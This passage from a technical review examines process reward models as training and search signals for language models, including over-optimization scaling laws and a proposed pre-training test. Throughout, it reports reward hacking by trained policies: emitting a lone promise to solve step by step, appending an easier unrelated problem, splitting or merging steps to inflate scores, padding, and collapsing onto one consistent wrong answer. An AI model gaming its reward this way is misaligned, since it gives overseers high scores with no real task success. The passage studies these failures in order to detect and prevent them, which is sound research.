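A bounded return limits what the policy can gain from length, but it can't correct a PRM that overrates a particular kind of text. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems in two runs, each using the score from a different public PRM as the only reward. Neither run summed the step scores.

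Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with a Skywork PRM's score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. To find out what the policy had learned, they had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43 per cent of the gain. They attribute that share to style.

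The other 57 per cent remained after the rephrasing, but accuracy stayed near zero, so this doesn't show that reasoning improved. The PRM may have been overrating elaborate content as well as fluent wording.

With a Qwen PRM, they used the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to output only a single statement that it would solve the problem step by step. This is much the same failure as the birthday greetings in Cheng and colleagues' runs, since a solution without claims has no wrong steps.

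These runs are a hard test because the policy could solve almost none of the problems at first, so it produced few correct solutions for any reward to reinforce. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems. The results show that a PRM's scores can climb to near their maximum without any gain in accuracy, but not how much accuracy a capable policy would lose.

### A judge that writes out its reasons

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) got better results from a PRM that generates an explanation before its verdict on each step. To label its training data without an answer key, they had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took the majority vote on each step. They then used the 14-billion-parameter PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math 7B.

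Several versions of the reward failed, in ways that depended on the form:

- **Final verdict, no format rules:** The policy attempted the question, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the added problem and gave full marks. Rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to near zero.
- **Share of correct steps:** When this share made up 40 per cent of the reward, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. A solution that had 19 steps early in training had 39 later on.
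- **Step rewards divided by the number of steps:** The policy put the whole solution into one step.

The second failure comes from averaging the step scores. In a four-step solution with one wrong step, 75 per cent of the steps are correct. If the policy splits the three correct steps into 19 and leaves the wrong one as it is, the share rises to 95 per cent, although the mathematics has not improved.

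The successful version used only the PRM's final verdict on the solution, and gave no reward unless the solution had exactly one marked answer and no text after it. Over six benchmarks, the policy reached 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 for training on known answers and 34.5 before reinforcement learning. The advantage held when Rahman and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, with the PRM-trained policy ahead on all six benchmarks, by 3.7 points on average. Training with a PRM that judged the steps without generating explanations had no such advantage.

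One possible reason a fallible judge could beat an answer key is that it reads the steps and can reject a correct answer reached by luck, which an answer key would reward. The judge may also pass on some of the knowledge of the larger model that labelled its training data. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. Running a 14-billion-parameter judge on every solution also takes far more compute than comparing two answers.

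The result is also weaker evidence for step rewards than it looks, because the reward was a verdict on the whole solution. A version that used the step verdicts more directly scored higher still on three of the benchmarks, at 44.0 per cent against 41.1. It did not reward wrong steps in accepted solutions or penalise correct steps in rejected ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, it too led the policy to pad its solutions.

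### Turning the step reward off partway

A step reward may help early in training and hurt later. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested this on an agent that edits film trailers, with Qwen3.5-9B as the policy. A task can take dozens of turns, each with a tool call or another action, and the final product gets an outcome score. A language model judged every turn to provide the step reward, and a different model made the judgements used in the outcome score.

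Training ran for 50 updates. One run kept the weight of the step reward at 0.5 throughout, and another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30. The table gives results on 81 tasks from films not in the training data. In "Fine Cut", the longest type of task, the agent adds sound and transitions to a rough edit.

| Training reward | Score, all tasks | Score, Fine Cut | Tool calls per task | Runs cut off before finishing |
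|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and step reward, fixed | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and step reward, reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The judge gave higher scores to turns in which the agent inspected the footage and reasoned about it. This is sensible in moderation, but the agent did it so much that it often used up its budget before delivering anything. With the reduced weight, the agent kept much of this behaviour but nearly always finished, and the outcome score no longer fell late in training.

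Almost nine-tenths of the overall gain over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long tasks mix good and bad turns more, so a single score for the whole attempt is less informative about any one turn. They chose the period from update 20 to 30 after seeing when the fixed-weight run began to decline, so a developer with a new task would first have to find the right period. The test also covers only six films.

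### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the company's reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The third reason, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts it, is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" (over-optimization during training), and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

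The difficulty of defining a step affects training as well as labelling. A usable definition often exists, since agent tasks divide naturally into turns, and Rahman and colleagues taught their policy to mark its steps with tags. But once the reward depends on where steps begin and end, the policy can move the boundaries. Theirs learned to write one giant step under one reward and dozens of tiny ones under another.

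Judging steps has become easier, at least in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues' best PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the best earlier public PRM in their comparison. They also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels, and the majority votes matched these hand labels on 89 per cent of the steps. This report has no comparable evidence for subjects without clear right answers.

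The evidence on reward hacking supports DeepSeek's warning when a PRM is the only source of reward and format is unrestricted, but it is less clear that hacking is inevitable in general. Cheng and colleagues kept their main runs stable with a small share of known answers, Rahman and colleagues did so with format rules, and Zhao and colleagues avoided the decline by removing the step reward in time. However, all of these policies had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and R1 was a much larger project. A longer run also gives the policy more time to find errors in a frozen PRM. Both Cheng and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues propose updating the PRM alongside the policy, which would bring back the retraining that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

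### Training on solutions found by search

On the indirect route, the PRM never rewards the policy. It guides a search, and the search produces examples for the policy to learn from. A typical loop works like this:

1. The current policy and PRM search for solutions to a set of training questions.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and discards the solutions that don't match.
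3. Developers train the policy to reproduce the solutions that remain.
4. They count how many of the finished solutions below each prefix in the search tree were correct, and use these shares as new value labels for the PRM.
5. The improved policy and PRM search again.

If search finds correct solutions that the policy would seldom write, the policy can learn to write them without search. The next round of search then starts from a better policy and may solve harder questions. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) combines self-training with tree search guided by a process reward, and the *rStar-Math* system takes a similar approach.

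Step 2 is the main protection against the PRM's errors. Suppose 1 per cent of the policy's solutions contain a flaw that the PRM overrates, and search triples the ratio of flawed to sound solutions. If the policy learns to reproduce whatever the search returns, that ratio triples in each round, and the share of flawed solutions grows to 21 per cent after three rounds and 71 per cent after five.

Now suppose that every sound solution passes the answer check but only one flawed solution in five does. Each round then multiplies the odds of a flaw by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and after five rounds fewer than one solution in 1,000 is flawed. In this example, the share of flawed solutions falls as long as the check passes fewer than a third of them.

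The filter doesn't catch flaws that leave the answer correct. Repetitive lines after a correct answer always pass, so the policy would still pick up the habit at the same rate as without the filter. A solution whose errors cancel also passes. If the policy writes 6 × 5 = 35 in Mia's problem and then 12 + 35 = 42, it still gets the correct change of 8 dollars. The filter also shifts the training data towards questions that the search can already solve, since the others contribute nothing.

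### Results from the loop

*ReST-MCTS* reports that its policies improved from one iteration to the next, but the average scores can hide a substantial loss in mathematics. The averages cover MATH, a set of hard science questions called GPQA Diamond, and the hard part of a Chinese examination benchmark. Between the first and second iterations, one language model's average rose from 27.6 to 29.0 per cent. Another's rose from 24.8 to 26.5, mainly because its Chinese examination score rose from 17.1 to 26.3, while its accuracy on MATH fell from 31.1 to 24.4.

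DeepSeek also tried a loop like this for R1. It used a value model to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, then trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting solutions. The attempt failed, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons. Text has exponentially more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and the value model affects every step of the search but is hard to train well. DeepSeek concluded that tree search can help at test time with a value model trained in advance, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own searches remains difficult.

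Imitating only the accepted solutions also discards what the policy could learn from failed ones. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so that training can penalize the steps that led to wrong solutions. In its experiments, learning from the wrong solution about which the policy was most confident gave an average accuracy 0.86 points higher than learning from one chosen at random. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that confident mistakes are the most worth correcting. Because the rewards come from checked answers, errors in a learned scorer have less influence on training.

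### When there is no answer key

Without known answers, the most obvious way to decide which solutions to reward or imitate is agreement among samples. Rahman and colleagues tried it as a reward, treating the most common of 16 answers as correct. At first the policy improved about as much as it did with real answers. After 150 training steps it collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earns the maximum reward. The same kind of voting had worked well for producing the PRM's training labels. There, the model that checked the solutions stayed fixed, so training could not make its votes agree regardless of whether they were right.

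Filtering solutions with the same PRM that guided the search removes little of the risk, because the search has already favoured text that the PRM overrates, so flawed solutions are likely to pass. A second scorer helps only where its errors differ from the PRM's. Zhao and colleagues took this kind of precaution by using different models for the step rewards and the outcome judgements, though both came from the Gemini family.

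Some tasks have no answer key but do have an exact check, such as a proof checker or a thorough set of program tests, which can replace the key in the loop. Where only a learned judge is available, Cheng and colleagues' mixture suggests that developers could obtain answers to a tenth of the questions and use the judge for the rest. So far the evidence for that proportion comes from mathematics problems of similar difficulty, where the questions with known answers were a random sample of the whole set. If developers can check only the easy questions, they would learn little about how the policy exploits the judge on the hard ones.

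## What search results predict about training on the same verifier

Several of the training runs in the last section failed only after hundreds of updates, while the PRM's scores were still rising. A developer would rather learn of such a failure before training starts. Search looks like a way to do this, because it applies the same PRM to an unchanged policy and its budget is easy to raise. If accuracy falls as the search grows, perhaps training on that PRM will fail too. The prediction rests on three premises:

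1. Search and training both push up the same proxy, the PRM's score.
2. At a large budget, search returns the kind of text that a policy trained on the scores would write.
3. If one method runs into an error in the PRM, the other will run into it as well.

Each of the three holds only under certain conditions. If all three held, a decline in search performance would predict a decline in training, and continued improvement in search would suggest that training was safe.

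### The order of the scores and their size

Best-of-N and the pruning steps of beam search depend only on the order of the scores, so they would select the same text if a developer squared every score. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are and on the formula that turns them into a return. Gao and colleagues' training collapsed when the return summed the PRM scores, but succeeded when they clipped the scores and used differences between adjacent steps. A search guided by that PRM would have given the same result before either run, so it couldn't have predicted both outcomes.

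A perfect ranking can also make a poor training reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the time $t$ that training needs to raise the true reward by a fixed amount. They prove that

$$t\ \ge\ \text{constant}\times V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the starting policy's outputs, averaged over the training questions. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the ranking.

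A second theorem shows that training a policy on a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can be arbitrarily many times slower than training the same policy on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This is possible because the inaccurate model can still score one good output far above the rest, which gives training a clear direction. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output.

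For best-of-N, the accurate model is the better choice by definition, since it always picks the best of the samples, but training can favour a different PRM. Suppose half of the policy's solutions to Mia's shopping problem are correct. PRM A gives 0.51 to every correct solution and 0.50 to every wrong one. PRM B gives 0.90 to every correct solution, 0.10 to four-fifths of the wrong ones and 0.90 to the rest. With A, best-of-N returns a correct solution whenever there is one, and with B it sometimes doesn't. But the average gap between correct and wrong solutions is 0.01 for A and 0.64 for B. In a policy with a single adjustable number, the first update with B would be 64 times as large. A developer could scale up A's scores, but that would also scale up any noise in them.

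Razin and colleagues also trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters on human-preference data. In some cases, a proxy reward with more variance gave better results than the true reward. They prove that a reward model can separate one policy's outputs well but barely separate another's, so a result with one policy may not carry over to another.

Exact value estimates can also help search without helping training. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, consider a reward for the progress that a step makes:

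$$A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here $V^\mu(s)$ is the chance that a policy $\mu$, the "prover", finishes correctly from prefix $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is its chance after step $a$. If the prover is the policy in training, adding this reward to a reward for correct answers leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, because standard reinforcement learning already credits steps this way. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different policy as the prover.

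### Two curves for two methods

The attempt to predict over-optimization from a measured curve goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its comparisons of responses, then optimized a policy against each proxy with best-of-N and with PPO.

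Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Each method has its own fitted constants $a$ and $b$. A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is $a-2bd$, so

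$$d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, so

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R^*=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

The best-of-N curve falls back to its starting level at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times its own peak distance.

Putting the same invented constants into both formulas shows how differently they behave.

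| Constants | KL at the best-of-N peak | Best-of-N peak reward | KL at the RL peak | RL peak reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 1 nat | 0.5 | 7.4 nats | 1.4 |
| a = 1, b = 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.0 | 403 nats | 5.0 |

Halving $b$ multiplies the KL at the peak by 4 for best-of-N and by 55 for reinforcement learning. The constant $a$ is the initial slope of the best-of-N curve, but the reinforcement learning curve has an infinite initial slope, so there $a$ is the true reward at $d=1$, where the logarithm is zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near the origin.

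A fixed conversion between the two sets of constants seems unlikely, because both best-of-N constants changed smoothly as the proxy grew, while $a$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Prediction worked well within one method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

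Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true reward and less over-optimization with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, so a comparison between reward models could carry over from one method to the other even though the location of the peak does not. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted true reward against the proxy's score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in the proxy score at first, and it then peaked at a higher true reward than best-of-N.

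These experiments scored whole responses to general instructions, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton leave beam search to future work, so neither curve comes from a PRM-guided search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. This suggests that the curve's shape depends more on updating a policy's weights than on any one reward model.

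There may also be a ceiling that search and training share. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, limit the gain in true reward by the amount of data behind the reward model. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. After $M$ comparisons, no method can gain more than

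$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given question. With 100,000 comparisons and $p$ = 0.01, the second term is 7.6 nats, so moving further than that cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data raises it by only 14 per cent.

The proof doesn't depend on how a policy uses the comparisons, so it covers reranking, search and training alike. If a search has reached the limit of the data, training on the same reward model can't exceed it. The formula gives an upper limit but doesn't predict when accuracy will fall. It fitted well when Aouad and colleagues tested it with best-of-N and direct reweighting of the policy's outputs, but they didn't test it with reinforcement learning or PRMs.

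### Text that search hardly ever samples

By the KL bounds, a long, strict search can move as far from the base policy as many training runs do. It may still shift towards different text than training does, because it samples every new step from the unchanged base policy.

Suppose a PRM gives the highest score to a kind of empty step that the policy writes once in a million attempts. A search with 256 candidates per step on 500 ten-step problems samples 1.28 million steps, so it has a 72 per cent chance of sampling the empty step. One occurrence can spoil at most one of the 500 problems, or 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. A training run with 200 updates, each on 512 ten-step solutions, samples about a million steps and has a 64 per cent chance of sampling the empty step. If it does, the update makes the policy more likely to write that step again, later solutions contain it more often,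 and it may come to dominate the policy's output. The search's accuracy curve would look normal even though the search samples the flaw about as often as training does.

The birthday greetings in Cheng and colleagues' runs are probably a case of this kind, since a policy for mathematics problems would almost never begin with one. Setlur and colleagues found a more ordinary case, in which a strong prover's chance of solving a problem stays high after a step that only restates the question. When they used that chance as the training reward, instead of how much each step changed it, the policies learned only to rephrase questions. Such steps could waste part of a search budget, but search would not make the policy write them more often on the next question.

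A drop in search accuracy is therefore more informative to a developer than no drop. If flawed text is common enough to cause the drop, the policy already generates it fairly often, and training can start to reinforce it from the first update.

### Errors that average out and errors a policy can learn

Whether a decline in search carries over to training should depend on the kind of error that causes it. This is an inference that none of the works discussed in this section tested directly.

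Random error should hurt search more than training. A search makes an irreversible choice from one score per prefix, while training combines the scores of many solutions. Suppose good steps score higher than bad ones on average by half the standard deviation of the noise. If a search compares one good step with one bad step, the good one scores higher 64 per cent of the time. If training in effect compares the average scores of 100 good steps and 100 bad ones, the good steps have the higher average more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Noise still makes each update less reliable, so training would need more samples, but it would usually move the model in the right direction.

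Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy. If the reward and noise have equal variances, the expected true reward rises half as much as the proxy. Such noise therefore doesn't explain why the true reward eventually falls, which they attribute mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data.

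Random errors in the PRM's scores can fail to average out when training repeats a small set of questions many times. If the policy learns to reproduce one solution that a frozen PRM overrates, the PRM gives it the same inflated score each time, so the random error acts like systematic error on those questions.

Systematic error should hurt training more than search, provided the policy can learn to produce the overrated feature. If a PRM overrates very short solutions, it harms a search only when the policy happens to write one, but training can teach the policy to write one every time. Other systematic errors may do no harm in either setting. For example, if a PRM adds 0.1 to the score of every solution to a geometry problem, it changes neither the ranking of solutions within a problem nor how each one compares with the group's average.

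A bad training run also does lasting damage because it changes the model's weights, which search leaves unchanged. A PRM has to read the reasoning it scores, whereas OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it hides a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) from its automated graders.

### One PRM in both roles

Testing the prediction directly would require enlarging a search with one policy and one frozen PRM until accuracy falls, and then training the same policy on the same PRM. Four projects come close, but each lacks part of this test.

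The earliest example is Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2023). Its PRM design raised accuracy both in reranking and as a training reward, but it later worked poorly for guiding beam search with other policies.

Setlur and colleagues report large gains in both roles. They used Gemma policies of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and ran beam search guided by a weighted sum of the policy's predicted chance of success and the prover's predicted progress. The search matched an ORM choosing among 128 complete solutions with a tenth of the compute for the two smaller policies and a fifth for the largest. The paper's abstract reports a smaller gain in compute efficiency, 1.5 to 5 times. Part of the advantage comes from the scorer rather than the search. With the 9-billion-parameter policy, using the scorer only to rerank finished solutions gained 4 percentage points over the ORM.

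In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over training on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training data. But the training reward also included the true outcome, which protects against many errors in the learned part of the reward. The scorers differed too, because the main searches measured progress with a prover that takes the best of four attempts, while the training runs used single-attempt provers.

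In a separate search test with single-attempt provers, the 9-billion-parameter prover worked best for the 2-billion-parameter policy, and the 27-billion-parameter prover worked best for the 9-billion-parameter policy. Only the two smaller provers were tried in training, and the 2-billion-parameter one worked best for both policies. The policies had also received extra training before reinforcement learning began, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, choosing a prover by its search results would have led to the wrong choice for training.

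Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used the same PRM for search and training on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy and the PRM both started from Llama 3.2 3B, and the PRM learned to predict success from 10,000 of the policy's own attempts. At each turn, the system sampled 16 possible actions and took the one the PRM scored highest, which is a step-level search that keeps a single prefix.

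The search raised success on 134 unfamiliar tasks from 64.9 to 67.9 per cent, a gain of four tasks. Training on the same PRM raised it from the same starting point to 73.9 per cent, a gain of twelve. The PRM was therefore more useful as a reward than the small gain from search suggested. Using it to choose the trained policy's actions raised success again, to 84.3 per cent, so the PRM still contained useful information after one round of training.

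In the same work, Choudhury trained a policy with a PRM based on 10,000 attempts. After 400 training steps, success fell from 82 to 70 per cent while the process reward kept rising. When he tested search with 1 to 32 candidates per turn, early policies gained a lot and later ones gained less. He attributes the smaller gains partly to over-optimization. He also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement among them would reveal the problem. All their scores rose together, which suggests that they shared the error.

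The sharpest contrast comes from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), in which Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter language model on the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised PRM learned from the human labels, while the unsupervised one learned from the probabilities that the original language model, given several solutions together, assigned to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

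The two PRMs were equally good at choosing the best of eight solutions, averaging 60.0 and 60.1 per cent on three benchmarks, but they behaved quite differently in reinforcement learning with Cheng and colleagues' minimum form. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B as the policy, training on the supervised PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Training on the unsupervised PRM ran to the end without visible hacking and reached an average of 54.3 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent for training on known answers. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B, both PRMs led to hacking before training ended.

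| PRM | Used for selection | Used for training | How the two tests differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Reranking beat a majority vote, but beam search later did badly | Accuracy rose | The later searches used other policies |
| Setlur and colleagues | Beam search matched ORM best-of-128 with 5 to 10 times less compute | More than 7 points above outcome reward alone | Different provers, and training added the true outcome |
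| Choudhury | 64.9 to 67.9 per cent | 64.9 to 73.9 per cent, but in another run 82 fell to 70 | The gains share a PRM, and the decline comes from a separate test |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, supervised | 60.0 per cent with best-of-8 | Collapse within 50 iterations | Selection used an instruction-trained version of the policy |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, unsupervised | 60.1 per cent with best-of-8 | 54.3 per cent, against 52.6 for known answers | Selection used an instruction-trained version of the policy |

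The tie at best-of-8 is weak evidence against the prediction, because choosing among eight solutions is a mild test, with a KL bound of only 1.2 nats. All ten PRMs that Gadetsky and colleagues compared scored between 60.0 and 60.8 per cent, so the test barely separated them. They also ran selection with up to 256 solutions and diverse verifier tree search, but report those results only for the unsupervised PRM. A similar run with the supervised PRM might have shown a decline before training did.

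A looser comparison casts more doubt on whether a PRM that works well in search is safe to train on. Liu and colleagues' most successful searches used Skywork and Qwen PRMs, but PRMs from the same two families failed as the only reward in Tiwari and colleagues' training runs. The cases aren't matched, because the training runs used problems far too hard for the policy.

None of these projects trained a policy on a PRM after seeing search results decline with the same policy and PRM. The central claim, that a decline in search predicts a decline in training, therefore remains untested.

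*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for reward models that score whole responses. It evaluated more than 100 models on 1,865 questions in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. For most questions, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, but the paper describes them only as a helpful signal for PPO. One reason is that training could go much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the highest-scoring reward model wasn't always the best one to train on. A developer who ranks PRMs by their search results should therefore at least run the search with the policy that will be trained.

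### A test to run before training

A search can still be a useful check if it uses the right policy and score and the developer looks at more than overall accuracy. No one has validated the following procedure as a whole. It needs 500 questions with known answers, none of them from the training set.

1. Sample 256 solutions per question from the policy that is about to be trained.
2. Score each solution with the formula that training will use, such as the sum or the minimum of the step scores. Leave out any reward for a correct answer, because with it best-of-N would simply pick correct solutions.
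3. Calculate the accuracy of best-of-N for N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.
4. Run beam search with M = 4 at N = 4, 16, 64 and 256, and use the same formula to choose the final answer.
5. Score the samples from step 1 again with a second PRM that learned from different data.

Using the training formula in step 2 can expose a fault in the formula rather than the PRM. If training will add up step scores, best-of-256 will favour solutions with many short steps, revealing the problem before any update. For a formula such as Gao and colleagues' differences, where the credit changes from step to step, the average return per step is a rough substitute.

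The main plot should show the true accuracy of the selected solutions against their average proxy score, with separate curves for easy, medium and hard questions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results suggest that selection and training are easier to compare on this plot than on one against KL divergence. A second plot should compare selected wrong solutions with randomly drawn wrong solutions by length, number of steps, repetition and missing answers. A third should show how much the scores vary among solutions to the same question, since Razin and colleagues' theorem links low variance to slow training.

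| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N accuracy falls at high scores, and the wrong winners share a feature | Do not train on this reward. Change the formula or the PRM and repeat the test |
| Best-of-N keeps improving, but beam search declines | Suspect pruning or a loss of variety. This is no reason to rule out training, so try a short run |
| Both decline, the wrong winners have nothing in common, and averaging the two PRMs helps | Suspect random error. Try a short run with more samples per update |
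| Both keep improving | The policy doesn't yet write any exploit often enough to matter. Try a short run with accuracy checks |
| Scores hardly vary within a question | Expect slow training even if selection works well |

With 500 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 2 percentage points, so a fall of one or two points means little unless it recurs in repeated runs.

The test takes a lot of compute. Best-of-N needs 128,000 solutions, and the beam searches generate about as much text as another 170,000. A training run with 200 updates of 512 solutions generates only about 102,000, although the updates also take compute. The full test therefore makes sense before a much longer run. To compare several PRMs or formulas, a developer can rescore the same 128,000 solutions and run the beam searches only for the best candidates.

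Every favourable result in the table leads to a short training run, because only training can reveal text that the base policy almost never generates. A run of 100 updates, with accuracy measured every ten, would have caught the collapse that Gadetsky and colleagues saw within 50 iterations. It would have missed the collapse that Cheng and colleagues saw at about step 270, so the accuracy checks have to continue for as long as training does. The checks also need known answers, because in Choudhury's results neither the process reward nor a group of PRMs gave any warning.

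Repeating the best-of-N part of the test on versions of the policy saved during training also helps. A kind of text that appeared once in a million steps at the start may later appear once in a hundred, which is frequent enough for selection among 256 solutions to find it.

Developers who have already trained policies on other rewards can also predict the result of training on a new one by combining those policies' output probabilities, as Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) do in *PoEM*. They choose weights that make the combined changes in probability match the new reward on a small set of samples, then test the match on held-out samples. When the new reward is a mixture of the old ones, the prediction is often about as close to the trained policy as a second training run would be. The method can predict an exploit only if some mixture of the earlier policies already tends towards it, and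 *PoEM* did not test it on PRMs.

To find out whether the search test works, researchers would have to train on PRMs that fail it as well as those that pass. If developers train only on the PRMs that pass, they will learn which of those lead to bad policies, but not how many of the rejected PRMs would have led to good ones.
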